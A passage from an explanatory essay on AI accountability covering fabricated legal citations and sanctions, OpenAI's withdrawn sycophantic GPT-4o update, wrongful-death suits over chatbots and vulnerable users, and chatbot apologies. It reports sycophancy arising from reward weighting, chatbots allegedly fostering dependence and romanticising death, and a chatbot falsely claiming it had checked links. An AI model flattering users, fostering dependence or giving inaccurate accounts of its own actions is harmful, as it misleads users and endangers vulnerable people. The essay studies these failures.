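- **Disclosure.** Lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI if the client asks, or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. They must also follow any disclosure rule the court has.

Courts have started to write more specific rules. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes similar proposals in Texas and California. The Fifth Circuit considered an AI certification rule for all its cases but decided against it.

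A rule requiring lawyers to verify their citations seems more useful than one that only requires them to disclose AI use. With disclosure, the judge knows where to look, but the citations may still be false. Disclosure also depends on lawyers recognising that they have used AI. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found the writing assistant Grammarly among the tools named in recorded incidents, and a lawyer might regard using it as proofreading rather than AI use.

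### Counting the cases

According to Demir, Charlotin's database listed 2,203 cases worldwide on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 cases, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support, so checking a citation involves confirming both that the authority exists and that it supports the point.

The database covers rulings in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. Charlotin also includes some rulings where nobody confirmed the use of AI, and describes this as a judgement call. An entry may record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions. The total also excludes fake citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not mention in a ruling.

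In the United States, more of the recorded cases involve people representing themselves than lawyers. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026, of which 885 involved self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers. The remaining 20 or so involved others, such as expert witnesses.

### Do sanctions deter?

By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by 12 October 2026. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Nine months after the warnings from the *Ayinde* hearing, Judge Grimshaw (2026) had to rule on a similar issue, a solicitor's use of AI in an appeal.

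These figures show that sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases, but not whether sanctions have made such filings less likely. Suppose lawyers draft 1,000 filings a year with AI and 5% contain a fake case, which makes 50 bad filings. If AI use then grows to 10,000 filings and fear of sanctions cuts the rate to 2%, there will be 200 bad filings, four times as many, even though the sanctions worked. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for fakes, which raises the count further.

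Growth in the number of entries involving American lawyers has slowed. The number rose almost fifteenfold in 2025, and at the pace of the first nine months, the 2026 total would be a little more than twice that of 2025. Lawyers may have been deterred, or most of those inclined to use AI may have already started.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, doubt that sanctions will solve the problem, because courts impose them unevenly and only after the fact. They cite judges who have said that lighter penalties failed to deter lawyers. These judges see many filings, so their opinion is informed, but they have no way of counting the lawyers who were deterred.

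The penalties are also fairly small. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment. The median payment was $3,000. A professional body is even less likely to punish someone without a law licence.

A better test would check a random sample of filings from before and after a court adopted a rule or announced a severe sanction. Liu and colleagues have built a tool that could help. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors they had planted in extracts from legal briefs. It also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made before LLMs existed, and an audit would need to allow for such mistakes. But about six in ten of its alarms were false, so people would have to check each one.

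### How often the tools are wrong

Liu and colleagues also gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT's default model and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% with a 2024 GPT-4o model, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The researchers counted only cases that did not exist or had the wrong name, so the full error rates would be higher.

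Even a low error rate can put a fake case in a long document. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at an error rate of 1.23%, and about a 74% chance at 6.57%. Errors probably cluster in practice, which would lower both figures. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so there is more to check.

The usual figures for research tools sold to lawyers are now old. They come from a study published in 2025, in which Magesh and colleagues found that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although some vendors had advertised them as free of hallucinations. These rates are per query and include misleading uses of real cases, so they cannot be compared directly with the ChatGPT figures. Lawyers still get into trouble with such products. In April 2026, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris* admitted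 using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit warned that tools from trusted legal companies carry the same risk.

Demir tested whether models may go wrong because they choose an answer even when none is right, using models available in October 2026. Each of 5,314 questions showed an extract from a court opinion and asked which of several legal conclusions the cited case supported. Demir removed the right answer from 1,670 questions, so the model should have chosen "none". Six LLMs chose a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of these. They were mostly cheaper models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest systems might do better.

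A second model can catch some of these errors. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of a set of questions that included both kinds. When Demir accepted its answer only if a cheap model of a different type agreed, the rate fell to 9.4%, but the share of questions that a person had to check unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A lawyer would usually prefer the extra checking, but nearly one in ten questions would still get a wrong citation.

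### The moral crumple zone

If a tool is known to make mistakes, it may seem unfair to punish only the person who used it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protect the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame after a control-room light led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

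Most lawyers who file invented cases do not fit this description well. They chose to use the tool, they decided what to file, and they could usually have checked whether a case existed in a few minutes. Ayinde's barrister, for example, could have searched a free government website. A hospital doctor who has to sign a hundred AI-drafted letters in a day fits it much better. Laws that require a person to oversee an AI system can create the same problem if that person has no time or power to intervene.

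Some people in law firms are closer to the doctor's position. The email about "cosmetic errors" in Ayinde's case went out under a paralegal's name, and the first judge could not have known that she had not written it. Ayinde later gave up his right to keep his lawyers' communications private, which let the High Court see that the barrister had drafted the email and that the paralegal's supervisor had approved it, changing only "me" and "I" to "we". The court cleared her completely. In a Colorado case from 2023, a lawyer falsely blamed an intern for his fake citations and was suspended.

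Courts can take these differences into account. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, took responsibility for the brief's errors and said he had received it at the last minute.

It is harder to say whether people representing themselves should be expected to check their citations. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a decision, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. Free American databases have gaps, so a case missing from them may still be real. Canada has a free national database with nearly complete coverage of recent decisions, which makes it fairer to expect everyone there to check.

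The main argument for holding lawyers personally responsible is that someone has to check the citations. If lawyers could blame the software, they would have less reason to open the original decision, and their opponents and the court would have to do the checking. The law centre in Ayinde's case had never checked its barristers' citations. After the court became involved, its head told staff to check all of them. This is only one example, but it shows how a personal duty can lead an organisation to change its procedures. The duty is fair when the lawyer has the time and means to carry it out, and when courts also question the managers who control both.

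### Have the makers of the tools had to answer?

In all these cases, the courts sanctioned lawyers and their firms. A court's power to punish a false filing covers the people who appear before it, not the company that made the software. No well-known ruling holds the maker of a legal research tool liable for an invented case.

Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* finds that courts in China, Germany and the United States increasingly hold AI providers responsible for managing hallucinations. But a lawyer who sued over invented cases would have a weaker claim than the Munich publishers had against Google, because the lawyer chose the tool and had a professional duty to check its output. A vendor that had promised citations free of hallucinations would be easier to sue.

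Courts often do not record which product was involved. In 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A product could therefore contribute to dozens of false filings without anyone noticing the pattern. Judges could begin to fix this by asking every lawyer who explains a false citation to name the tool and version that produced it.

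## Lawsuits over chatbots and users in distress

Families have sued AI companies over deaths that they say followed months of conversation in which a chatbot agreed with a lonely or suicidal person. A lawyer can expose an invented case by looking it up, but no similar check works here, because each reply may be kind, and even true, while the conversation as a whole makes things worse. Much of the families' argument concerns sycophancy, an LLM's tendency to agree with its user too readily. OpenAI withdrew a version of its main model in April 2025 because of sycophancy.

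### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

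OpenAI trains a model by scoring its responses with several reward signals and adjusting it to make high-scoring responses more likely. These signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

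In an invented example, a user plans to quit a job tomorrow with no savings. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the candid reply has the higher total, 0.76 to 0.63. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

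The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

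OpenAI released the update despite the unease of a few testers, because the numbers were good and users had liked it. It later described this as "the wrong call". User approval was a poor safeguard because it had also helped to cause the problem, and a model that has learned to please people will do well on a test that measures their approval.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions, and to explain the known limitations of small updates.

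This account was frank and identified a decision that people had made. But in Bovens's terms, OpenAI volunteered information without being held to account. It chose what to disclose, and no forum could ask how many vulnerable users had talked to the model that weekend or what had happened to them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. OpenAI released the withdrawn GPT-4o update two weeks later, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' lawsuit concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o, the kind that OpenAI went back to because they were more balanced.

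Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that the company put engagement ahead of safety and that ChatGPT became a "suicide coach" for their son. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they say ChatGPT built a relationship with him and distanced him from the people who could have supported him.

The parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content but never ended a conversation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also say that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. In October 2025, they added a claim that the company had twice relaxed its rules for such conversations in the year before Adam died.

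OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, he had told the chatbot that he repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

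The two accounts of the conversations could both be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still, in the many messages in between, become a teenager's only confidant. A court would have to read the whole record to judge the chatbot's effect. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the family's complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, which kept them from the public. In December 2025, the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

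*Raine* has not reached a verdict. In February 2026, California's courts put twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, under common management in San Francisco. By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December 2026 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

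Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. In one of the newer lawsuits, his father alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas without being asked, and romanticised death. He also alleges that when Mathias said he was thinking of suicide, the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. A test of factual accuracy might have missed this alleged behaviour, because the chatbot's statements about ancient philosophy could all have been correct.

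### Why the families attack the design

The Raines' *Complaint* (2025) lists seven legal claims. The main ones rest on three theories.

| Theory | What the family has to prove | How it applies to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or its design did more harm than good | It encouraged dependence and kept talking to users in danger |
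| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk and gave no adequate warning | Parents and users did not know that long conversations could be harmful |
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have | It released the model without enough safety testing |

In every case, the family also has to show that the failure was a substantial cause of the death. Under California law, once the family shows that the design contributed to the harm, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

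The Raines plead the first two theories partly as strict liability, which applies to products and does not require proof of carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes California rulings on both sides of this question. In 2023, a Los Angeles judge refused to treat social media apps as products but allowed negligence claims over them to proceed. The families in San Francisco could therefore lose this argument and still pursue negligence claims.

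The lawsuits challenge the chatbots' design partly because American law strongly protects speech. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court held that product liability law covered the physical book but not the ideas in it. Those readers could at least point to false information, whereas a family whose child received months of sympathetic replies may not be able to identify any one sentence that caused the harm.

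A claim about design avoids that search. It concerns choices that people at the company made, such as whether to check users' ages, keep memories of earlier chats, or end a conversation when someone is in danger. The company's records may show what those people knew when they made the choices.

Sycophancy is the hardest feature to classify as design or expression. It results from training decisions, but it appears only in the model's replies, so OpenAI could not reduce it without changing them. A court that wanted to separate design from expression could look at the remedy the family seeks. A required age check would not suppress any opinion, unlike a rule against bleak philosophy.

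### The Garcia order

A federal judge in Florida considered both problems in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to AI characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's suit to go ahead. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that she treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims targeted its design rather than ideas or expression within the app. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. Conway allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

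Conway left open whether AI output has constitutional protection until she had more evidence. People sometimes overstate her decision as a ruling that it has none. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she made no finding that the app had harmed Sewell.

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so the judge never had to answer the question. Her order shows that a design claim can survive an early challenge, but no appeals court reviewed it and it does not bind Judge Schulman. The settlement may have compensated the families, but it also spared the companies from explaining their decisions at trial.

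### What the states add

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They coordinated the suits and share outside lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June.

The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice, and used flattery and simulated emotion to make people dependent on it. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states have not yet proved these claims.

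When a family sues over a death, the court has to decide why that person died. An attorney general suing under state consumer protection law can usually win by proving that the company misled consumers, without showing that its statements caused a particular death. The court then judges the accuracy of the company's own claims about safety rather than the chatbot's answers.

The remedies are also broader. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation and the surrender of profits, PPC Land reports. An order to change the product could protect other users, while compensation goes to a family for its own loss. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children as part of an $18 billion settlement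 that covered claims by nearly every state.

The breadth of the new suits is also a weakness. They cover bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking and AI agents that hack other companies, and some ask for limits on self-improving models. Evidence about a teenager's conversations would do little to prove most of these claims. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that eight states is also a small group compared with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

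OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lack and wanted rules for the whole industry. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all predate that release. However, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

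### How strong is OpenAI's defence?

Causation is probably OpenAI's best argument in *Raine*. Suicide usually has several causes, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Adam had never used ChatGPT. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that the chatbot changed the outcome. But a cause can be substantial without being the only one, and a person already at risk may be easier to harm. Chat logs preserve his conversations with ChatGPT unusually well, but they contain little about what was happening at home or at school.

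The argument that users are responsible for their own choices carries more weight when the user is an adult. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the act of the person who dies, which can break the legal link to someone else's earlier carelessness, although there are exceptions. The link is weaker still when a user harms someone else. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

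OpenAI's argument from its terms of use is weaker, because makers generally have to allow for misuse that they can foresee. OpenAI told the court that Adam had misused ChatGPT, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, and called this "unforeseeable use", as quoted by TechSpot. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Claims Journal (2025) that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In its account of the sycophancy problem, published months before the suit, OpenAI said that it tested models on questions about suicide, so it had foreseen that people would raise the subject.

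Free speech protects users as well as the company. People may discuss suicide because they are grieving, writing a novel or trying to understand their own thoughts, and these are good reasons. If any dark conversation could lead to a lawsuit, a cautious provider would shut down all of them, including those with people who had nobody else to talk to. This is a good reason for courts to avoid rules about subject matter, but a much weaker objection to parental controls or a well-tested response to a crisis.

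OpenAI can also point to benefits for other users. Heinz and colleagues found in a 2025 trial that symptoms of depression fell more among adults who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, than among people on a waiting list. Staff supervised the conversations, so ordinary ChatGPT may not have the same effect, but the result does show that keeping distressed people away from chatbots could deprive some of them of help. Popularity is weaker evidence of benefit, because people may value a companion that is bad for them. Many users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, and the company brought the model back for paying customers within days.

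### Distress and long conversations

In October 2025, when it had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week (roughly 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% (roughly 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (roughly 1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

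These figures show that OpenAI cannot treat such conversations as unexpected. They do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because about one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service of this size will have many users at risk.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation went on. In October it reported that its newest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI itself defined good behaviour and chose conversations where failure was more likely, so the figure does not measure the models' reliability in ordinary use.

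Independent researchers have mostly tested short exchanges. In a RAND Corporation study, researchers asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and found a need for "further refinement". Fortune (2025) reported the study on the day the Raines sued. The study could not show how the chatbots respond late in a long conversation.

Au Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, came closer to the conditions in these lawsuits by running eight models through 16 scripted conversations of twelve messages each, in which a user's delusion gradually grew. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested help or tried to steer the user to safety. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory reported that chatbots became worse at noticing teenagers' mental health problems as conversations grew longer. Both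 tests used people or scripts posing as users, and the models are now old. Twelve messages is also very short compared with the months of conversation in the lawsuits.

### What a duty of care would require

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. American law does not usually require people to rescue strangers, but it does require them to avoid making a danger worse. Much of the litigation therefore depends on whether ChatGPT failed to help users or increased their risk by encouraging dependence and agreeing with their despair. Some relationships also create a duty to protect. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect anyone to whom a patient poses a serious danger. Chatbot providers have no such established duty, though the comparison with therapists becomes more natural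 as people use chatbots for emotional support.

An accuracy test scores one answer at a time. To meet a duty of care, a provider would have to examine whole conversations, including ones that resume over weeks. It would have to look for mistakes by the model and for changes in the user, such as sleeping less, withdrawing from friends, or returning to the same thought of death. It would also have to check whether the chatbot continues to disagree when the user wants it to agree.

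The provider would also have to act on what it detects. If the Raines are right that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of messages, better detection alone would not have helped Adam. But detection is imperfect, and some responses can do harm. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are in danger, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people who are in danger and 9,985 who are not. Only about 12% of its alerts would be right, so calling the police on everyone it flagged would do serious harm.

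A reasonable provider would match its response to the strength of the evidence of distress. After a weak sign, the chatbot could ask directly whether the user is safe and encourage contact with someone they trust. After stronger signs, it could stop the harmful line of conversation, offer a crisis service, and bring in a trained person. Alerting a parent makes more sense for a child than alerting relatives does for an adult, though not every home is safe. These steps also need testing, because ending a conversation abruptly could leave a person more alone.

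The duty would continue after release. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy problem within three days because the change was sudden and affected everyone. Slow harm to a small group would be harder to see in average satisfaction scores, so the company would have to look for it among the users most at risk. It would also need to record the warning signs, the changes it considered and its reasons for rejecting any of them. Some deaths may occur even when a company takes reasonable care, and a jury would need that record to decide whether a death was unavoidable or resulted from carelessness.

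## Whether a chatbot that apologises is accountable

Most people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot never sue, but some complain to the chatbot itself, which usually apologises at once and may explain what went wrong. This looks like answerability. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, examines these exchanges.

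### How users confront a chatbot

Erdal used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Allen Institute for AI recorded the conversations with users' consent between April 2023 and April 2024. After filtering by length, language and content, Erdal searched the remaining 97,729 for words such as "wrong" and for repeated apologies. The search led to 24 conversations in which a user kept pressing the chatbot about an error, and Erdal analysed six of them closely.

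Users corrected the chatbot, sometimes politely ("isn't it 8758 not 11195?", about an asteroid's number) and sometimes by writing only "wrong" and leaving it to guess again. They also tested it with questions they could already answer. One user, who had a passage by an ancient Greek author open on a website, asked the chatbot for the full text, got invented lines and left. Others suggested a cause for the error and asked the chatbot to confirm it ("did you hallucinate?"), or just complained.

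The chatbot's replies tended to follow the way the user raised an error. A student studying a Canadian right-to-die case got an apology each time they called a statement incorrect. When they instead told the chatbot to leave out the patient's family, about whom it had made a false claim, it rewrote the paragraph without apologising. Erdal calls this performative accountability. The chatbot produces what reads like an account because the user has treated it as accountable, although it has no memory of why it made the error.

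A chatbot's apology can mislead the user further. One user trying to get round the restrictions on an iPad received a series of dead download links and asked the chatbot whether it had made fake websites. It replied "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading them, which the user took as an admission of deceit. But the user had begun by telling the chatbot to play a character that makes up answers, and a confession was a likely response to the accusation.

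Erdal chose the six conversations because they were interesting, so they can't show how often any of this happens. The models are also old, and current chatbots can often look things up on the web.

### Three dead links

In April 2023, a user asked a chatbot for the page where the computer maker Acer offers drivers for a particular laptop. The chatbot gave a link that led to an error message. When the user reported this, it apologised and supplied "the correct link", which was also dead. The user suggested trying Acer's Japanese site and got another apology and a third dead link. The user then complained about having to find the page alone, adding, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." The chatbot apologised again and said the link might have changed "since I last checked".

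The chatbot had never checked any link. Earlier in the conversation, it had correctly said that it had no access to the laptop's manual, so the user had some reason to expect it to admit its limits.

At the first of Bovens's stages, the user did receive an explanation, but it was false, so it could not help anyone to fix the problem. At the debate stage, the user could question the chatbot, but its answers followed the complaints and drew on no record of what had happened. Erdal describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito that shows why such questioning is of little use. A chatbot said that 9791 was not a prime number, changed its answer when the researchers asked if it was sure, and changed it back when they asked again. (The number is prime.)

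At the judgment stage, the user reached a verdict but was also the only person to bear a consequence, because they still had to find the page. The people who could have changed the system, at OpenAI and at the institute that ran the service, took no part.

A current chatbot with web access could do better at the first stage. If it opened the page and kept a record of the error, its explanation could be true, and somebody could check it.

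### Commitments and consequences

Even a true explanation might not make the chatbot accountable. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) distinguishes conforming to a norm from taking part in it. A program that labels photographs of tigers "tiger" conforms to a norm of English. A person who says "there is a tiger" also commits, among other things, to there being an animal and to having good grounds for saying so. Others can object that the animal is a leopard, or challenge the norm itself by asking who decided to use the word that way. Someone who takes part in the norm can answer both challenges.

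Schlangen argues that even a very accurate system would still need this, because accuracy assumes a single correct set of norms, which many words lack. Gardeners disagree about what is a weed, and in 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes.

Schlangen adds that a speaker suffers the consequences when a commitment turns out to be unwarranted. A language system cannot suffer them, so the organisation that deploys it has to take on its commitments. The Canadian tribunal did much the same when it made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's false statement about refunds.

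Schlangen was writing about GPT-3, which could do little to defend a claim. Current chatbots can cite the standard behind a classification and argue that the standard is bad, so the part of the distinction about ability is now less clear. The point about consequences still holds, because a chatbot has no money, licence or job to lose.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to reach a similar conclusion. For Habermas, a speaker implicitly vouches for a statement's truth, its appropriateness and their own sincerity. Monti argues that an LLM cannot do this because it lacks the necessary relations to the world, to other people and to an inner life. It would help if a chatbot could show which training sources lay behind an answer, but in Monti's view this would not give it those relations.

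### A test with three prompts

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad tried to find out whether a model's explanations count as reasons by the philosopher Robert Brandom's standard. For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment that other people keep track of. Speakers are entitled to a claim only while they can defend it, and if it conflicts with something else they accept, they may have to withdraw one of them.

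In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The response favoured regulation instead. According to the response, adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, and AI companions can give real comfort, although they carry risks such as dependency.

The second prompt told the model to reconsider in harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model called these concerns serious but kept its conclusion, pointing out that governments regulate social media without banning it. Muhammad objects that the model never explained how people can be choosing freely if a company is manipulating them.

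The third prompt presented a hypothetical in which long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. The model replied that such findings would contradict the benefits it had claimed and make a ban easier to defend, but it never said that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a view should change but did not revise its own.

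This was one conversation with one model on one question, and Muhammad was the only judge. Nobody gave people the same prompts for comparison. The studies were also hypothetical, so a conditional answer was arguably the right one. A model that withdrew its claim immediately would have done better on the test, but the chatbot that kept changing its answer about 9791 also withdrew its claims immediately. The test therefore cannot distinguish taking responsibility for a mistake from giving in to pressure. A better test would mix good objections with bad ones, check whether the model yielded only to the good ones, and check later whether the changes had lasted.

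Muhammad accepts that many people would hedge similarly, but replies that others can later hold a person to what they said, whereas the reader supplies the continuity between a chatbot's statements. This argument is better than the test, but it concerns the chatbot's place in a social practice, which three prompts could not have tested.

### Does memory make a difference?

Memory could supply some of that continuity, but an LLM on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next, as Bertina and Shakeri (2026) explain in *Irresponsible Counselors*. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is using the text of the current conversation or records that the provider stores elsewhere. Bertina and Shakeri therefore consider a model's promise not to repeat a mistake technically empty.

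That is true of the bare model but less true of a product built around it. If the chatbot had responded to the laptop complaint by saving a note to open every link before offering it, and then loaded that note into later conversations, the correction would carry forward for that user. If the provider put the same rule into the standing instructions, or trained the next version on such failures, it could carry forward for everyone. Stored conversations would also let users hold the chatbot to its earlier statements.

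Memory and later training weaken the argument that a model cannot carry a correction forward, but they do much less to answer the argument that it faces no consequences. Like a sanction, training makes some behaviour less likely, but it compensates nobody. The provider also decides what to store and when to replace the model, and could delete a stored correction without telling the user.

### Credible advice and accountable software

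In *Credible LLMs*, a talk at the University of Stuttgart, Löschke (2025) proposes judging LLMs by their credibility, a standard that does not require them to bear consequences. A credible expert only needs to know the subject and be truthful, whereas trust in Baier's sense involves relying on someone's good will, which Löschke thinks AI systems lack. Löschke writes in the abstract that LLMs should be judged by credibility "rather than" trustworthiness, but asks for both in the slides, reinterpreting trustworthiness as alignment with ethical values.

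Löschke turns truthfulness into three design requirements. The model must not nudge people towards a particular course of action, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to expertise it doesn't have. If a tenant asked about a deposit, a credible chatbot would state the law correctly, say where local rules might differ, and leave the decision about suing to the tenant. Testers could measure much of this. The laptop chatbot would fail because it implied that it had checked the link.

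The standard applies to expert advice. The ban on nudging would be wrong for a suicidal teenager, whom a chatbot should steer towards help. The standard also does not specify who compensates the tenant when a usually credible chatbot gets the law wrong.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) examines what software would need to take part in accountability by keeping records, explaining its conduct and accepting remedies. Cranefield and Oren also want the software to be able to demand explanations from others.

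They illustrate this with an imaginary earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle that is not on its map. The delivery is hours late, and the wounded get worse. A human operator asks the robot why it didn't request a new aerial survey. It answers that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator cuts the limit to one hour, sends a large drone with the supplies, and orders more frequent mapping flights, postponing the drones' maintenance to make time for them.

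A few days later, several mapping drones break down. The operator's supervisor investigates, finds that the operator never asked a technician about the postponed maintenance, and makes it compulsory to do so. The robots' explanations were useful, but a person chose the remedy and had to answer for the new failure it caused.

Cranefield and Oren consider an account successful if it explains what happened and the system works better afterwards. In the laptop case, a log would show that the chatbot had never opened the page, and a new rule would make it do so. They list four kinds of remedy: correcting the failure, punishing those responsible, compensating for harm, and preventing a repetition. Software could often correct the failure and prevent a repetition, but someone with money would still have to pay any compensation.

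The paper is a research agenda that leaves many problems open. An agent cannot know in advance which facts an investigator will want, and a complete log may be too long for a person to follow. An agent could also blame bad luck for every failure. Each inquiry may also add rules that burden blameless agents, which Cranefield and Oren compare to the growth of university paperwork.

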